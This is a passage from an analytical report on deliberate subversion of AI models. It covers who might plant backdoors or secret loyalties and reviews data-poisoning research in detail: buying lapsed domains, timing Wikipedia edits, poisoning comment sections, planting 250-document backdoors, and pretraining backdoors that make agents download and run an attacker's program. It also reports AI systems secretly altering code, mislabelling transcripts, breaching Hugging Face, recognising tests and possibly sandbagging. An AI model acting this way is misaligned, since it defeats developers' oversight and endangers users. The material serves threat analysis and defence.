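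Another experiment found that accidental flaws were weaker than planted ones in models that recognise traffic signs. The researchers searched for small patches that would make each model misread a sign. On clean models, no patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. But the experiment covered only one kind of image model and one kind of trigger, and a flaw that works half the time could still be worth exploiting.

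The strength of a flaw doesn't show where it came from. Reese and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, whose trigger is an ordinary feature such as a red car. The attacker leaves the pictures unaltered and mislabels some of those that contain the feature. A model that gets red cars wrong could have this backdoor, or it could have learned from a carelessly labelled dataset. Vassilev and colleagues cite a more general result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. An investigator would need to know how the examples got into the data, and may not be able to learn that from the finished model.

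### Intent, authorisation and disclosure

A definition of subversion could depend on whether someone intended the behaviour, whether they had permission to add it or whether they concealed it. These tests give different answers in the hard cases.

| Case | Intended? | Unauthorised? | Undisclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted by an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secret loyalty ordered by a chief executive | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
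| Legally required censorship that users know about | Yes | No | No |
| Legally required censorship that users don't know about | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accidental misalignment or natural trojan | No | No | Often, because nobody knows of it |

Requiring intent rules out accidents, which the other tests can't do reliably. For example, a developer who hasn't noticed a natural trojan hasn't disclosed it either, so a test based on non-disclosure wouldn't exclude it. But intent alone is far too broad a test, because developers deliberately shape nearly everything about how an assistant behaves. It also matters whose intent is considered. An engineer who unwittingly adds poisoned text to a dataset hasn't deliberately subverted the model, but the author of the text may have.

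Lack of authorisation is a good test for subversion by intruders and disloyal employees, but it fails for the people who grant the authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model might therefore get one without breaking any company rule. Under NIST's definition of an integrity violation, one could even argue that the model performs as intended, because the executive sets its objectives.

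US law may not cover every case of model subversion. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

Non-disclosure is a better criterion for the case of the executive, and it also gives a reasonable answer for censorship. If a government requires models to avoid certain subjects and a developer tells users which ones, users may object, but they know about the restriction. If the developer keeps the rule secret and the model presents its answers as complete, the model is serving the government without the users' knowledge. Many cases will fall in between. A notice that a model "complies with local law" discloses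 very little to someone who doesn't know the law, and a developer might inform a regulator but not the public.

Banerjee and Aarne raise the related difficulty that news organisations and social media platforms already impose editorial policies, so the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred even without AI. Disclosure can't make that line clear, but it lets outsiders check whether the model behaves as its developer says it does.

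Secrecy alone is still too broad a test for subversion. Reese and colleagues describe a defence called BackdoorAlign, in which a developer trains a model to associate a secret prompt with safe answers, then adds that prompt to users' messages so that the model stays safe even after a customer has fine-tuned it on harmful examples. This behaviour has the structure of a backdoor, since it is deliberate, hidden and triggered. It differs from subversion in its purpose, which is to keep the model safe.

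Disclosure cannot entirely replace authorisation either. If an intruder swaps a company's model for a malicious one and then boasts about it, the change has been disclosed, but the company's model is still subverted until someone restores it. This is a reason to keep both halves of Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized". Subversion is also deliberate, unlike accidents, and malicious, unlike defences such as BackdoorAlign. In the most disputed cases, the people in charge of a model change it themselves, so whether the change counts as subversion has to depend mostly on whether they disclose it.

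## Who might subvert a model, and what they would need

Subversion is deliberate, so its likelihood depends on who would want to attempt it and what they could access. Security specialists set this out in a threat model, which identifies an actor and describes their goal, access, knowledge and resources, and the consequences they would face if caught.

Small differences in a threat model can change which attacks are feasible. An outsider who wants to corrupt a coding assistant can publish text online and hope that the developer collects it. An employee may be able to alter the dataset in storage. Google draws this contrast in its security framework for AI. An outsider who learns how the developer filters its data can write text that is more likely to get through, but still can't change anything inside the company.

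The table covers six kinds of actor. It mostly follows Banerjee and Aarne's profiles but gives senior executives and criminals their own rows.

| Actor | Likely access | Subversion within reach | Main deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Hacked accounts, recruited staff, suppliers, public data | Any form, including backdoors in military systems | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Employee | The data, code or weights they work with | Backdoor or narrow loyalty | Prosecution, civil liability |
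| Senior executive | Anything their authority can open | Secret loyalty | Discovery by staff or outsiders |
| Misaligned AI system | Data and code it writes for later models | Backdoor, or loyalty to its own goals | Retraining or withdrawal |
| Terrorist group | Public data | Crude bias or simple backdoor | Military retaliation, prosecution |
| Criminal group | Public data, published models and datasets | Backdoor in a tool that victims download | Prosecution, better-paid alternatives |

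Actors can also work together. Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) includes combinations of states, insiders and AI systems in its threat model. For instance, an employee could plant a loyalty with help from a model that has no safeguards.

### States, employees and executives

Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely to attack AI integrity. States have strategic reasons to do it, large budgets, and teams that can keep working on a well-defended target. They have also attacked critical technology before, for example with Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems. Triton didn't involve an AI model, so the ranking is still a judgement about motives and means.

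If investigators identify a state as the attacker, it faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne add that even states have a limited stock of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) and may not want to use one up on a less important target.

Getting into an AI company may not be the hardest part of subverting its models. In December 2026, Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 in RAND's framework for protecting model weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) puts them "at or just below level three" of five. The framework is about theft, so a poor score suggests that a state could get in and copy a model, which is easier than changing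 one without anybody noticing.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Employees have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak, but they face prosecution if caught. Some may work for a foreign intelligence service, while others may have a political cause or a grievance. Junior researchers are a particular concern because they handle training data and weights directly and attract less attention than executives do.

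An employee might be able to swap a widely used model for another instead of poisoning data. In a January 2026 note, Forethought said it suspected that frontier AI companies don't reliably prevent such swaps, and that a swap could be much easier than a sophisticated poisoning attack. Some companies may have tightened their controls since then.

Senior executives are harder to deter because they have authority over the people who would investigate them. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a period of sudden progress, when an executive might be tempted to give a very powerful model a secret loyalty, perhaps even to seize power. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that people with unchecked power abuse it. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, since its cars contained software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. Outside researchers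 helped expose the deception, and the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American allegations. An executive who controls the internal checks mainly has to fear discovery from outside, so deterrence depends on how well outsiders can examine the model.

### Terrorists and criminals

Banerjee and Aarne judge that terrorist groups are also moderately likely to attempt an attack, but less likely than states to succeed. Small budgets and limited skills would push them towards crude poisoning of public datasets, which developers can detect more easily. "Moderately likely" may be too high an estimate. The suggested goals are to bias a model that millions of people use or to disable American military drones. Poisoning web text is a slow and uncertain way to bias such a model, and it would affect a drone only if the drone's developer happened to train on that text.

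Researchers found in 2026 that AI agents can help create backdoors, which reduces the skill an attacker needs. An attacker would still need access to a model that other people use. But Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let many moderately skilled attackers do what once took a state's resources, so the total risk could rise even if each attack is fairly crude.

They leave criminals off their list of main threats because they think there is little money in subversion. Ransomware, data theft and stealing model weights pay better for less work. They consider one exception, in which an attacker makes a financial model too optimistic about certain shares, buys them, and sells once other investors have followed the model's advice. But nobody can predict how much traders will rely on the model, regulators look for unusual trades, and the attacker has to buy at the right moment.

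This argument is convincing for the most advanced models, the only ones Banerjee and Aarne set out to cover. It is weaker for models and datasets that anyone can download. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's commands on the victim's computer. A criminal could use this to steal passwords or install ransomware, as criminals already do by other means. Subversion can also make money directly, since whoever held the key to the backdoored loan model that Goldwasser and colleagues imagined could sell approvals.

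Criminals therefore belong low on a list of threats to leading AI companies, but higher on the list for a small firm that builds its products on downloaded models.

### AI systems as attackers

An AI system that works for its own developer may already have access that a human attacker would have to steal. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic heavily uses two models internally, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data.

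In its April 2026 risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed whether the model could use such work to poison its successors' training data. To give a successor a persistent hidden goal, the model would have to supply enough poisoned data to change the successor's motives. Each example would have to be too subtle to serve as clear evidence, and there would have to be too little visibly suspicious data to prompt an investigation. Doing all of this at once is hard because making the examples subtler or fewer tends to weaken their effect.

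A goal that appears only in certain circumstances would be easier to put into the data. But the model would still have to write the code that produces the dataset without alerting an automated monitor. It would also need a trigger that auditors wouldn't happen to use but that would either occur naturally after release or serve as a signal between AI systems.

Anthropic gave most weight to motive, having seen almost no sign that Mythos Preview would want to make a later model both misaligned and deceptive. The attack would also take more data than the model could produce in one session, so a single strange episode wouldn't be enough. The company considered these points a moderate safeguard and its checks on training data a weak one. Automatic filters covered much but not all of the data, and staff checked samples by hand. These checks would probably catch a large quantity of suspicious material,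 but could miss a change made to a small part of a dataset after filtering. The company thought its monitoring of the model's actions was more likely to catch that.

The report put the overall risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Since the data checks are weak, this judgement depends heavily on the model's inclinations, which are hard to establish. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, leading models secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling is worrying because developers can train other models on labelled transcripts. But these were case studies in artificial scenarios, so they don't show how often models would do such things in real work.

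A model can also cause a security breach without any long-term aim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. It also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. An intruder on such a platform might be able to alter models that other people download, but this would rarely help a model pass a test. Anthropic similarly thought that Mythos Preview's tendency to overstep limits was unlikely to lead to data poisoning.

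METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a related ability, running AI agents inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations of this kind, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months. The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, so the published findings may be somewhat too favourable.

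In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model, as very low. By August, the company had raised its overall rating to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), writes that Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty. Its case that the risk was low rested largely on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Mowshowitz thought this was probably true for now but doubted that Anthropic would notice if it were false. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

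OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, drew about half as many flags for serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Apollo, an outside group, also found little misbehaviour when it tested Astra, but warned that this was weak evidence because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI acknowledged it would probably fail to catch Astra if the model deliberately underperformed.

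Punishment is unlikely to deter an AI system the way it deters an employee. Banerjee and Aarne list retraining and withdrawal as the consequences for a model that is caught, but a model about to be replaced anyway has little to lose from either. Developers have to rely mainly on monitoring the model and limiting what it can change.

### The coding-agent scenario as a chain of steps

In the 2028 scenario, Chinese operatives trick several engineers at an AI company into giving up their passwords, then use the accounts to study the company's data filters. They fill public code repositories with material that will pass those filters, so they don't need permission to change the company's own data. When the finished model recognises the habits of American programmers, it adds subtle flaws to the code it writes, such as a login check that mishandles rare cases.

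For the plan to work, the attackers must influence the data, get past the filters, have the model learn the behaviour, keep it hidden, reach the right users and exploit the flaws.

A security researcher has already taken the first step by placing text in public repositories that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, later learned from. Banerjee and Aarne cite this case and an experiment in which a language model failed to filter poisoned examples out of post-training data, even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. An outsider who poisons web text has less control over what the developer collects and keeps, so Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

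Researchers have demonstrated the learning step for simpler behaviour, using 250 documents to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights. The scenario requires more complex behaviour, because the model must recognise a kind of codebase, write a flaw that suits it and keep doing so after post-training. Minnich and colleagues show that a poisoned coding agent can carry out harmful actions, but their attacks target post-training.

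Evidence is mixed on how hard the behaviour is to hide. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small processing units. Advanced AI agents could detect the edits. Poisoned training data may spread its effects over many more weights, so the same method might not find them. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted by NDTV (2026), warned that backdoors from deliberate poisoning would be "especially difficult to catch".

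A popular model would reach its targets through ordinary use. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. The trigger must also be present, and they suggest that Chinese agents inside Western organisations could insert a passphrase into the code. The attackers must then find and exploit the flaws before someone repairs them. States do this with ordinary software flaws, but none of these experiments tested it with flaws written by a subverted model.

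If pₖ is the probability that step k succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded, the probability of the whole plan is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

The values below are purely illustrative. They compare an outsider who only publishes text with one who also knows how the filters work.

| Step | Without knowledge of the filters | With knowledge of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Influence the data | 0.9 | 0.9 |
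| Survive filtering | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Be learned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stay hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reach the target | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Be exploited | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole plan | 2.4% | 6.3% |

Each step has at least a 30% chance of success, but without knowledge of the filters, the whole plan has only a 2.4% chance. This explains why the operatives bother with the passwords. Even if the break-in had only a 50% chance of success, and failure ended the operation, their overall chance would be about 3%, still slightly better than 2.4%.

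Attackers can try more than once. Ten independent attempts, each with a 2.4% chance of success, would have a 21% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a filter that catches one batch of poisoned text will probably catch similar batches, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice.

The calculation also counts every failure as harmless, including late discovery, but much of the damage in the scenario comes after the company finds the backdoor, when nobody knows which code to trust. An attacker who mainly wants disruption could therefore benefit even if the behaviour is discovered.

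### Cheaper ways to get the same result

A sceptic would say that a state can bribe an employee, hack a network or use flaws that are already there. Parts of the scenario support this view. An agent who can add a passphrase to a company's code could often add a security flaw directly. The planted flaws also stay within the normal rate for AI-written code, so that code must already contain plenty of accidental flaws. The Hugging Face breach suggests that AI models can help attackers find and use such flaws, which makes planting new ones less worthwhile.

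A country that mainly wants to catch up in AI is even less likely to choose subversion. Three American agencies say that Chinese companies are copying leading US models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and doesn't require tampering with the original (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026).

The main reply to the sceptic is that one successful subversion could open many networks. Suppose that a bribe has a 30% chance of opening one company's network, while subversion has the illustrative 2.4% chance of success. Ignoring costs, subversion opens more networks on average only if one success opens about 13 or more. A widely used coding model might open thousands, so a state that wants broad access could reasonably prefer subversion, though a bribe would work better for a state that wants one ministry's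 files. Separate bribes also spread the risk, whereas one good audit could ruin the whole subversion plan.

Subverting a model also gives the attacker deniability. A bribed employee can confess, but a flaw written by a coding model looks like an ordinary mistake, and a passphrase in a file may go unnoticed. The attacker in the scenario is not fully protected, because stolen passwords leave traces and investigators may be able to recover the poisoned text from public repositories. They might then prove tampering without proving who was responsible. An attacker who never enters the company would be harder to identify, but would have to get past the filters without knowing how they work.

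## Poisoning the public text that models learn from

An outsider who can only publish text has to get that text into a developer's training data before it can change a model. A crawler must collect the page, software must extract the text, and the text must pass the developer's filters. The model must then learn the planted behaviour in pretraining and keep it through post-training. Apart from the DeepSeek R1 incident, the evidence comes from researchers who tested a few of these steps at a time. They worked on their own copies of the data because poisoning the real datasets could harm the people who use them.

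### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Research on poisoning used to assume that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider really could. They studied ten datasets that contain only the web addresses of images, most of them with captions, so each user has to download the images. Some website owners let their domain names lapse, and anyone who buys a lapsed name can put different images at the old addresses.

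An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought six such domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only error messages. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended 60% of the time. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used this method and found none.

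Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train models on copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The copying software went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. The edit would stay in the copy even after a volunteer removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker below that figure.

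Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Wikipedia could wait a day before finalising each copy, which would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch in time from about 50% to 90%.

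These remedies require a trusted original or a moderator. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, has neither, and it supplies nearly all the documents in several open pretraining datasets.

### From a comment to a training corpus

An attacker can add text to a web page without owning it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where automated accounts can post in large numbers. In their own copy of 181,857 Common Crawl pages, they replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

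| Step | Share that passes | What can stop poisoned text |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% of all pages | Compulsory accounts, posting limits, moderation |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | Removing comments or filtering them separately |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | Rules that keep only English text |
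| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | A classifier that scores whole pages |
| All steps | 0.13% of all pages | |

The last figure is the product of the others. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages (250 / 0.0013). Most would have no comment section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that, and could automate the work.

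Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is a larger share than Wikipedia's, which is 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But reaching 0.13% would require the attacker to post a comment on every page that has a comment section, without any site blocking it. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment sections let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the share would fall to about 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's.

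The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but they removed most of the same pages with their original comments too. 5.5% of the poisoned versions passed, compared with 7.2% of the originals. The filters score whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words barely changes the score. For the same reason, an attacker gains little by refining the comment. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly increase the share that passed.

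Someone who controls the whole page has more room to adapt its text to pass filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. Some trap crawlers in endless generated pages. One trivial formatting change raised the share of this text that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Another tool serves code with deliberate errors. Two-thirds of its samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. But a public set of filters for code, which checks format and not correctness, passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code.

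These tools are meant to sabotage models by making them worse, but someone could plant a backdoor the same way. Zhang and colleagues found 564 of the tools' documents in Common Crawl and one in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset. Common Crawl contains far more text than developers train on, so the FineWeb document is better evidence that such text gets into training data, though it is only one document.

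Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before training on it. This is a good defence against crude backdoors but a poor one against planted opinions. In a test by Graf and colleagues, gibberish survived paraphrasing in 1.2% of documents and a meaningless trigger word in 6.7%. Claims that one company's products were better than another's survived in 65.3%, because a faithful paraphrase preserves a text's meaning.

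Developers could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as suspect. But no filter that looks for a trigger can catch every attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a model a response to a secret prompt without including either the prompt or the response in the training data.

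### How many documents a simple backdoor needs

Researchers had usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports that a backdoor survived post-training when 0.001% of pretraining tokens were poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that share, an attacker has to plant more text as training datasets grow, and the largest models are the hardest to poison.

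Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation, but some of the smaller models received half or twice as much. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text.

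The payload was gibberish. This is easy to measure during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can't be measured until post-training has taught the model to refuse them. The measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in a text and pₜ is the probability a model gives to token t after reading the earlier ones. Less predictable text has higher perplexity. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

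The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight model. The larger model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

Further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed

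ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, if n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Other formulas might fit the data as well, but any good fit would have to show the same weak dependence on n.

"Near-constant" means that, over the range tested, adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned documents required. The pretraining runs included no number between 100 and 250, so the true threshold could be lower than 250 and could vary somewhat with model size. The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how far each training step moved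 the weights.

An attacker can't expect to create a backdoor just by publishing 250 documents. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, so they didn't have to be collected by a crawler or get past filters. They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Their language-switching backdoor nearly disappeared after they trained the model on 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour, although a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

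### Does the 250-document result make larger models more vulnerable?

In this study, small and large models were about equally easy to backdoor with the same number of poisoned documents. People often cite it, wrongly, as evidence that larger models are easier to poison. Banerjee and Aarne, for instance, cite it after writing that larger models are "more vulnerable to poisoning, not less".

Whether larger models are easier to poison depends on what stays fixed. If an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, a larger model will train on more poisoned documents because its dataset is larger. If the attacker controls a fixed number of documents, the result suggests that model size makes no difference. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger datasets draw on more sources and so give attackers more places to plant text, but the experiment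 didn't test how easily attackers can do this.

Larger models may learn more from each poisoned example, but in this experiment they were mostly also trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, so one effect could have hidden the other. The runs with half or twice the usual amount of text help separate these effects. A 600-million-weight model with twice the usual text and a 2-billion-weight model with half the usual text were each trained on 20 to 24 billion tokens. The attack worked similarly well on both, which suggests that size alone made little difference in that range. But the attack was so effective with 250 documents that a modest difference might not have shown.

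Banerjee and Aarne also cite better evidence for their claim, a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models did learn harmful behaviour faster from poisoned data. But that study concerns fine-tuning, where the attacker's examples are part of a much smaller dataset.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a payload more dangerous than gibberish. When triggered, it makes an AI agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it on the user's computer. The attacker can replace the program at any time, so a single fixed command gives them lasting control over what runs there.

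They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the total. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through a computer's command line. They trained it first on about 144,000 worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

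One kind of trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a type of ordinary file path that would already exist on the target's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the model's release. The table gives success rates at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs. Pass@1 allows the model one attempt per prompt, and Pass@32 allows 32.

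| Trigger | Weights | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Range of Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

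The backdoor rarely activated by mistake. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. On requests that resembled the rare-string tests but lacked the trigger, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability.

Hu and colleagues emphasise Pass@32 because a released agent may meet the trigger many times. The attack looks much less reliable on Pass@1, where the largest model ran the command about half the time when it saw the ordinary path and about one time in 55 with the rare string.

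The two measures also show that some prompts are far more susceptible than others. In one run with the rare string, the 4-billion-weight model had a Pass@1 of 4.0%. If every prompt were equally susceptible, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on 73% of prompts (1 − 0.96³²). The actual figure was 20%, so a minority of prompts accounted for most of the successes. An attacker would therefore have a better chance with many users making different requests than with one user repeating the same request.

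Post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary path, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% after the worked examples and 92.7% at the end. The score had averaged only 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format agents use to issue commands. Clean post-training taught it that format and so made the hidden behaviour usable. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily underestimate the danger.

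The style of the poisoned text made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent ran the command, while others described the connection between trigger and command in ordinary technical prose. With the ordinary path, the largest model's Pass@32 was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the connection from prose as if it were a fact and can apply it in new formats, whereas post-training more easily overwrites an imitated reply. They didn't test this explanation directly. The result is bad for defenders because technical prose, unlike fake conversations, has few features that a filter could detect.

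If poisoned text gets past the filters, a developer can still greatly reduce the damage an agent can do, whatever the trigger is, by keeping the agent in an isolated environment or requiring it to ask permission before running downloaded programs.

### Why the agent needed more than 250 documents

Hu and colleagues used far more poison than Souly and colleagues:

0.1% × 100 billion = 100 million tokens

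250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

That is about 240 times as many tokens. The documents were also shorter, about 200 tokens each, so there were roughly 500,000 of them, 2,000 times as many. The attack reported as "250 documents can backdoor a model" was therefore much smaller than the one reported as "poisoned web text can make an agent run malicious commands".

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, and success was zero in five runs with 250 documents. The comparison with the gibberish experiment isn't quite fair, because 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens. But success was still very low with 2,500 documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the gibberish experiment. The best result at that level was a Pass@32 of 1.4% and a Pass@1 of 0.07%, from the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string.

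An obvious explanation is that the payload is more complex. Almost any random output will do as gibberish, but to run the attacker's program a model has to reproduce an exact command, in the right format, in the middle of an unrelated task. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* provides some outside support for this explanation. Its gibberish backdoor survived post-training with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, whereas Hu and colleagues' largest model had a Pass@32 of only 0.8% with the rare string at ten times that share.

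Complexity can't be the whole explanation, though. The payload was the same in all of Hu and colleagues' main experiments, yet Pass@32 for the largest model ranged from 0.0% to 92.7%, depending on the trigger and the style of the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, while the agents' backdoor had to last through three further stages before it was tested. To isolate the effect of complexity, researchers would have to plant both payloads in the same models, with the same triggers and number of documents.

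Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, which a model can memorise. They leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could teach a model behaviour that requires more than memorisation, such as writing the tailored flaws in the 2028 scenario.

### What a model with 4 billion weights says about larger ones

The most advanced models are far larger than any in these experiments. Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, because average success rose with model size for both triggers. Other experiments found different trends.

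| Study | Weights | What happened to the data as models grew | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | More clean text, same number of poisoned documents | Little or none |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same clean text and same poison | Higher average success after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | More clean text and more poison, in proportion | Weaker effect after post-training |

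Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, pretrained models of every size chose the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. After instruction training, the shift fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. These models are small and the final differences are only a few points, but the trend is the opposite of the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The difference in payloads may matter, because instruction training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which could dilute a general preference, but is unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger.

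The trend in Hu and colleagues' experiment is also less steady across individual runs than in the averages. With the ordinary path, one run of the 0.6-billion-weight model did better than one run of the 1.7-billion-weight model. In extra single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached a Pass@32 of 20.8% and the 4-billion-weight model only 0.8%. The larger model had more clean text in these runs, so dilution may have contributed to its lower score. But the 1.7-billion-weight model also did much better than the 4.0% it averaged with ten times as many poisoned documents, so chance must play a large part. The jump from 13.1% to 92.7% with the ordinary path is too large to dismiss, but it is based on three model sizes with three runs of each.

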